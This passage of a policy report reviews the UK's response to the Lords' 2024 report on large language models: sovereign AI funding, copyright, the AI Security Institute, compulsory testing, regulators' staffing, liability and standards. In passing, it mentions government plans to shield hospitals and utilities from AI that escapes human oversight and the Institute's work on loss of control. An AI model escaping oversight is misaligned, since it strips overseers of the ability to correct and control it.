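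The largest new source of public money for AI companies is the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, launched it in April 2026 at the offices of Wayve, a British self-driving car company (Kendall, 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). The fund buys shares in British start-ups and can also offer them computing time and fast-track visas. According to City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs ‘British winners’*, it was meant for companies that do well early on but struggle to grow, and often sell up or move abroad, which is essentially the problem Benaich complained about.

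By June 2026 the fund had bought shares in three companies. In November it announced investments in Fractile, which designs AI chips, and Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems. It is also behind the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, which resembles the committee's idea of starting with businesses that benefit the public. It is too early to tell whether the fund can keep successful companies in Britain.

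### The options for a sovereign language model

The committee's most ambitious idea was a "sovereign" LLM, a model that the British state controls and can run on its own secure systems. Officials could use it for routine administration, and the state could adapt it for health care, education or intelligence analysis. Calder pointed out that Britain already had "fabulous resources" of public data for training specialised versions. The former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague had argued that such a model would make the country less reliant on outside suppliers. The committee thought the state could also use it to test new safety features.

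The committee considered three ways for the government to get its own large language model. It rejected buying a commercial model off the shelf as too risky. This would be quick and cheap, but the government would have too little oversight of the model's safeguards, biases and handling of private data, and would still depend on the supplier.

Building a model from scratch would give the state the most control, but it would require an expensive research project of a kind the committee thought government was poorly suited to run. In a footnote, the committee noted that the National Audit Office had criticised some earlier government digital projects.

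The committee leaned toward commissioning a model from an outside developer. The government would set the ethical and safety standards, and the developer would supply the software and expertise. The government would run the model under licence on its own secure computers, and departments could fine-tune smaller versions for their own work.

This was a sensible compromise. A developer could not easily cut off a model running on government machines, and sensitive data would stay on those machines. But it would not have made Britain independent, because the government would still need a developer whenever it wanted a better model, which would be often in a fast-moving field.

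Epoch gave the committee a rough estimate of $300 million to $600 million for building and maintaining the infrastructure for an LLM. It said renting enough cloud computing to train one model might cost $40 million to $100 million, although that much might not be available to rent. The rental figure covers only the computing for training, so the government would also have to pay for staff, data and running the model. The committee did not estimate what a developer would charge for its preferred option.

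The committee recommended only that the government explore whether it could acquire a sovereign model, and said that commissioning one "might work best". It was also cautious about how the state should use such a model, and thought it was too early to put LLMs in charge of critical infrastructure or legal decisions. Phil Blunsom of Cohere wanted heavy regulation of any use that affected people's life chances.

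Donelan replied that developing a sovereign LLM was "not suitable, and indeed may not be feasible" at that stage. She said the market was immature and changing quickly, and the infrastructure would be expensive. The government would instead work on improving open access models for its own use and keep the question under review.

Her answer was brief for a proposal of this size. It did not compare the committee's three options, explain why commissioning a model would fail, or give any costs. But her alternative had advantages. The state can run an open access model on its own machines, its developer cannot take it back, and adapting it costs much less than training a new one. Rapid progress since 2024 also supports her caution, because a model commissioned that year would have needed replacing by now.

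### Sovereign AI and dependence on overseas firms

The committee had used "sovereign" to describe a language model under state control. Labour adopted the word, but its Sovereign AI Unit, the government team behind the fund, mainly helps British companies and researchers. In its first year the unit gave computing time to a University of Cambridge project that models the behaviour of materials, and £8 million to OpenBind, a group producing data for drug discovery. These projects may be valuable, but they would not give a government department a language model.

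This programme could still produce a British LLM. The UK Sovereign AI Fund reported that some of the start-ups that applied for computing time were building frontier models. But the maximum investment advertised on the fund's website is £20 million, less than the lowest of Epoch's 2024 estimates for renting the computing power to train a single model. A company building a frontier model would therefore need most of its money from elsewhere.

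Ministers now share the committee's worry about dependence. When the government gave the fund another £60 million in October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." But the same package showed that Britain still depended on American companies. It included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million of credits for the laboratory to use their models.

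These credits are a good deal for the laboratory, which will get access to some of the best models in the world. But OpenAI and Anthropic will still own and control the models, so the arrangement brings expertise and resources to Britain without reducing its dependence on the companies that supply them.

The government has a clearer plan for chips. In June 2026 Starmer announced a strategy for sovereign computing and £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The October package added support for chip design in Edinburgh. If British designs succeed, they could give the country some bargaining power over hardware, but they would not give it a language model.

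In September 2026, technology executives asked the government to invest £20 billion in sovereign AI and warned that Britain could lose resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). That is 40 times the original size of the fund. Technology companies would presumably receive much of the money, so the figure is better read as an opening bid than as an estimate of what independence would cost.

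### Copyright and training data

Language models also need large amounts of text, and the committee did not think it fair for companies to profit from other people's work without permission or payment. It asked the government to say whether copyright law protected rightsholders well enough and, if the answer was unclear, to set out options for changing it. It also wanted a way for rightsholders to check whether developers had used their work, and large licensed datasets to help developers obey the law. OpenAI had told the inquiry that training leading models without copyrighted material was "impossible". Donelan restated that copying protected work infringes copyright unless the copier has a licence or an exception applies, but said that people disputed how this applied to AI. She left the question to the courts, although Rob Sherman of Meta had told the committee that the cases could take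 a decade or more. She supported greater transparency about training data, but the talks on a voluntary code had failed. Stowell called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", and argued that ministers could promise to clarify the law without commenting on individual cases. Labour has made some progress on licensed data through the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural material that was being piloted with 12 institutions, including the National Archives, in January 2026. The data measures the UK government listed that month did not include the change to copyright law Stowell had asked for.

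## The Safety Institute, regulators and standards

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted ministers to focus less on high-stakes AI safety, but many of its proposals would have created more safety work. It asked for compulsory tests of the most powerful models, new research by the AI Safety Institute, better-equipped regulators and accredited audits.

The committee could hold both positions because it objected only to a narrow idea of safety. It also wanted ministers to deal with discrimination, misuse of personal data and other everyday harms, and it thought some safeguards would help business. Zoë Webster of BT worried that her company would be held accountable for faults in a model it knew little about, and called such uncertainty "a limiting factor on adoption". Clear standards would make a company in that position more willing to buy a model.

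The committee thought a catastrophe unlikely within three years but worried that nobody would foresee one. It called this an "intelligence blind spot" that deserved "sober consideration". Testing a few models from a few companies is a limited response that would leave ministers time for other things. But the committee did not estimate the cost of the extra work or say what the institute should drop if its funding did not increase.

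Labour's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later made a similar case in evidence to a parliamentary committee. He said Britain would capture the benefits of AI only if people adopted it "with trust".

### The Safety Institute's tasks and record

The institute's original mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*. The committee's most urgent request, which suited that mission, was for the institute to publish an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe, with warning indicators.

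A warning indicator is a measurable sign that a danger is approaching. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said scientists understood these indicators well for pandemics but had not spelled them out for AI catastrophes. One indicator for AI might be a model's ability to reliably help a novice with a step in pathogen production that used to require a specialist.

The committee also wanted the institute to encourage developers to build systems that are safe by design. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, said that the civil aviation industry designs its software so that engineers can find and fix faults quickly. When a computer failure disrupted British air traffic control in 2014, engineers found the bug within 45 minutes. McDermid did not think anyone could yet analyse a language model that way.

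In the government's response, Donelan said that the institute would test models for misuse, loss of control and societal harms. She also pointed to an international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, but did not promise a set of warning indicators. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The first was the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, which ministers need in order to judge when a worrying test result calls for action.

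The Lords committee asked the institute to find ways of identifying and tracking open access models after release, and to review whether developers could safely publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model. Donelan said only that the government was working with open-source developers and that the institute would consider their systems. In their report of November 2026, the MPs still listed weak safeguards for "irreversible release" as a gap, and warned that Chinese open models were easy to adopt and hard to control.

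The Lords also wanted the institute to study societal harms and to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers. Donelan replied that it already worked with ethicists and would hire more experts on how technology affects society. But in February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute to reflect a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The committee had wanted more work on bias, having called language models "particularly prone to discrimination and bias".

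The institute kept working on loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) described its joint project with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. By October 2026 the institute had more than a hundred technical experts, up from 30 in April 2024, according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

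The institute has found it harder to secure access to models than to secure staff. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reported that it had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and that MPs wanted the next government to identify any companies that had refused. By October 2026 the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after working with leading developers and the US government, but it still depended on their cooperation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

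### Compulsory safety tests

The Lords committee had expected voluntary cooperation to run into trouble, and said it would be "naïve" to think it would be enough in the long term. It noted first that the people who make such promises can lose their jobs, citing OpenAI, whose board dismissed and reinstated its chief executive within days in November 2023. It also pointed to 25 years of litigation between governments and technology companies, and to the lack of any testing agreement with Chinese developers.

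The government also had no clear way to enforce its safety advice. Viscount Camrose, the minister, suggested that a company releasing a dangerous model might break an existing rule. The committee doubted this because no safety benchmark had legal standing and liability was unclear. The Health and Safety Executive could order some products off the market, but Parliament had not designed that power for language models.

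The committee proposed compulsory tests for "high-risk high-impact" models and wanted developers to share the results with the government. It also called for powers to make companies follow safety recommendations, suspend a model's release, recall it from the market, or order websites to take it down if it posed a credible threat to public safety. A take-down order would be the weakest of these powers against an open model, since it would not remove copies already downloaded.

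The committee considered size, computing power, cost, general capability and particular dangerous capabilities as criteria for deciding which models to test, and found none of them perfect. Computing power is relatively easy to measure, but a rule based on it could miss a small model that is unusually good at something dangerous. Capability is more directly related to risk, but officials may not know what a model can do until they have tested it. The committee suggested a combination of measures that could change with the technology.

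Setting the standard that models must meet would be even harder. McLean told the inquiry that no AI tests were comparable even to the first stage of a medical trial. Adriano Koshiyama, who runs the audit firm Holistic AI, pointed out that developers have the skills to build safeguards, while their customers bear much of the burden when safeguards fail. The committee left the benchmarks to the Safety Institute, working with industry, regulators and civil society, which was sensible given how immature the tests were. It did not say which body should have the power to stop a release.

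### The missing AI bill

Compulsory tests and recall powers would almost certainly need an Act of Parliament, but the committee advised against "extensive primary legislation" aimed solely at LLMs. A short Act covering only the most powerful models would be consistent with that advice.

Witnesses disagreed about whether to go further. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, did not want developers to have a "free pass" and said medicine and aviation showed that governments could regulate complicated technology. The software firm Mind Foundry feared that badly designed rules would hamper opportunities. Rachel Coldicutt of the consultancy Careful Industries warned that hasty rules can deter useful work, while late ones have to undo established business models.

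Donelan accepted that voluntary measures would not be enough forever and expected every country eventually to place binding requirements on the most capable systems. But she said the government would not "rush to regulate" before it understood the risks and how well safeguards worked. She did not say how it would judge when it understood them well enough. She promised an update by the end of 2024 on new responsibilities for developers, but her party lost office in July.

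Labour had promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models, as Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* noted. Its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, had said in February 2024 that a Labour government would legally require companies to share information from their tests.

No such law had arrived by late 2026. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, did not include a standalone AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*). That bill is closer to the opportunity-minded half of the Lords' report. In a debate on 4 June, a peer complained that the government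 was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" over a comparable approach to AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Ministers sounded firmer by the autumn. Narayan promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems they could not control. The Cabinet Office said the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI that escapes human oversight. It would also look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses. These measures could make essential services safer, but the government did not describe a power to stop a developer releasing a model. Ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

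Parliament's committees have become less patient. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The Lords had already requested several of the measures it found missing in their 2024 report, including safety evidence before release and a power to restrict or halt a model's use. The MPs went further, calling for controls on how companies use models internally before release, compulsory incident reporting and better protection for whistleblowers.

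### Regulators and their staff

Most uses of AI will never involve a dangerous frontier model, and the government was relying on some 90 existing regulators to oversee these uses. The Lords committee asked ten of the regulators how many specialists they had. The table gives their answers from late 2023, in full-time equivalents.

| Regulator | AI governance specialists | Data scientists and similar staff |
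|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office | 9 | Not given |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 1.5 | 2 |
| Bank of England and Prudential Regulation Authority | 1.5 | 82 or more |
| Financial Conduct Authority | Not given; 3 in an AI lab | 75 or more |
| Ofcom (communications) | 0 | 60 |
| Competition and Markets Authority | 0 | 12, plus 20 technologists |
| Advertising Standards Authority | 0 | 5 |
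| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 0 | 3 |
| Ofqual (examinations) | 0 | "A range of data experts" |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | 0 | 0 |

Ofcom had no dedicated AI governance staff, but more than 20 people were doing related work. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with discrimination by AI systems, had neither. It wanted data scientists but had little money to hire them, and too little to pursue cases in court.

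DSIT's central functions were supposed to make up for such differences. They had 23 staff, ten assessing risks and 13 working on analysis, co-ordination and delivery. In November 2023, eight months after the White Paper, an Ofcom director still did not know how the co-ordination would work. The committee blamed "prioritisation choices", and the delay is some of its best evidence that ministers had neglected their own plan while they built the Safety Institute.

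Donelan replied that the government had set up the risk team first and would formalise co-ordination next. It had published initial guidance and asked key regulators to set out their AI strategies by 30 April 2024. It had also announced £10 million to train and prepare regulators. Shared equally among 90 bodies, it would give each about £111,000, perhaps enough to employ one specialist for a year. The £10 million was a tenth of the Safety Institute's budget for its first two years. Donelan acknowledged that the money would not "fix all" of the problem, and said the government was considering more flexible pay for specialists.

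Regulators need legal powers as well as staff. Several lacked the expertise to audit an AI system or the power to demand information from its developer. The penalties they could impose also varied widely, so two companies that caused similar harm with the same model could face very different consequences. The committee asked for standard powers to gather information and carry out audits, with penalties large enough to deter serious wrongdoing. It also wanted joint guidance on problems such as inaccuracy and bias, which the Royal Academy of Engineering said were not any one regulator's direct responsibility. The government promised to review gaps in regulators' powers and expand its guidance.

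Relying on existing regulators still had wide support in May 2024, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called the approach right. Opinion had shifted by September 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a new law, and the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator with the "teeth" to enforce it. A single regulator could help with problems that cross sectors, but a medical AI system would still need scrutiny from people who understand medicine.

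### Liability

A hospital or bank may build a service on a model that another company trained and a third company adapted. If the service harms someone, it can be hard to tell who should pay. The Alan Turing Institute called this the "many hands" problem.

Microsoft said developers could hardly see many of the uses of their models, so they could not reduce the risks in those uses. BT, as a customer, did not want to be held responsible for training data it knew nothing about. Rob Sherman of Meta thought there should be responsibility at every level.

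McDermid compared the problem with aviation, where the manufacturer is ultimately liable unless the customer has made a mistake, such as poor maintenance. The comparison does not hold when a customer retrains a model, because the customer has changed the product. McDermid still thought the technology "far too complex to transfer liability to the user". At his suggestion, the committee asked the government to refer the matter to the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales.

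Donelan largely agreed with the diagnosis. The government's early findings were that businesses using AI might be "on the hook" for risks created by developers, and that existing law made it hard to hold developers to account. She said legal experts were reviewing the question, but she did not take up the proposal for a Law Commission review.

The question of legal liability was still open in 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) listed uncertain liability among the problems with existing protections, and the ten gaps the business committee identified included inadequate means of redress.

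### Standards and audits

The Lords committee thought accredited standards could connect many of these proposals. Experts would first agree on a standard for good practice, for example in testing for bias or documenting training data. Independent auditors would check companies against the standard, and an accreditation body would check the auditors. The government could then require bidders for public contracts to show that they complied.

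Standards could also help determine liability. A court or regulator could ask whether a developer had met the accepted standard and whether its customer had used the model as instructed. BT suggested that every developer supply a standard "model card", a short document describing how a model was built and how people should use it.

The system depends on the quality of the standard. If auditors only check whether a company has completed its paperwork, a certificate may give buyers false confidence. The committee warned against such "tick-box exercises". Audit firms also stood to gain from the proposal, and one of them, Koshiyama's, gave evidence in favour of it.

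Britain already had some of the necessary institutions. In 2022, DSIT, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory set up the AI Standards Hub, which helps organisations understand and contribute to international standards. Donelan agreed that standards were important but preferred to let industry lead in developing them. In her answer, she did not mention using public contracts to enforce them, the part of the plan the government controlled most fully.

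By late 2026, the government hoped that AI assurance, the checking of claims about AI systems, would contribute to growth as well as safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought Britain could become a leading exporter of it. But the committee also found that nobody routinely carried out independent checks of developers' safety claims, and listed this among its ten gaps. The Cabinet Office called the verification of such claims an "emerging field" and promised details of its support in the coming months. Narayan said that the AI Security Institute would take a significant role in technical standards and publish its initial priorities that afternoon.

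### Regulatory capture and conflicts of interest

Some of the loudest calls for safety tests came from large technology companies. This worried the committee because a test that Microsoft can afford may keep a start-up out of the market. Regulatory capture can result from lobbying, but it can also happen more innocently, when officials know too little about a technology and rely on a few companies to explain it.

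Andreessen Horowitz, a technology investor with its own reasons to oppose regulation, warned against a "government-protected cartel" justified by speculative claims about AI risk. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which releases open models, said that weak competition policy had already produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers".

The committee asked ministers to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy. It suggested measuring how new rules affected competition, bringing in outsiders to challenge officials' assumptions, training officials in the technology, and consulting publicly on proposed standards. It also said safety tests must not create undue barriers, particularly for open access developers. These conditions were sensible, given that the committee also wanted more regulation of powerful models and more staff exchanges with industry.

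Ian Hogarth's appointment raised questions because he and his investment platform had put substantial money into companies directly connected with the policy he was to lead. DSIT said he had agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or tools to make them safe. The committee questioned him in public and spoke privately to the department's most senior official, and was reassured by how seriously the government took the matter. It said there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy.

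The committee objected that the public knew little about the measures and that the government had set no deadline for confirming they were complete. It proposed releasing more information about such arrangements for senior AI roles and confirming publicly, within six months of an appointment, that they had been carried out.

Donelan replied in April 2024 that everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, which officials then dealt with under an agreed process. Stowell was "disappointed" and wrote that protection against capture had to go beyond declaring interests. She added that even an unfounded impression of closeness between officials and technology leaders could damage public trust.

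In her letter of 16 May, Donelan said that promoting competition was already a core aim of the government's plan for digital regulation, and that a bill before Parliament would give the Competition and Markets Authority new powers. On capture, she argued that the government now had its own experts and relied less on outsiders. In-house experts can challenge a company's claims better than officials without technical training, but she also said that many of them had come from leading AI companies, which is why Stowell wanted stronger safeguards. Donelan did not commit to the six-month public statement.
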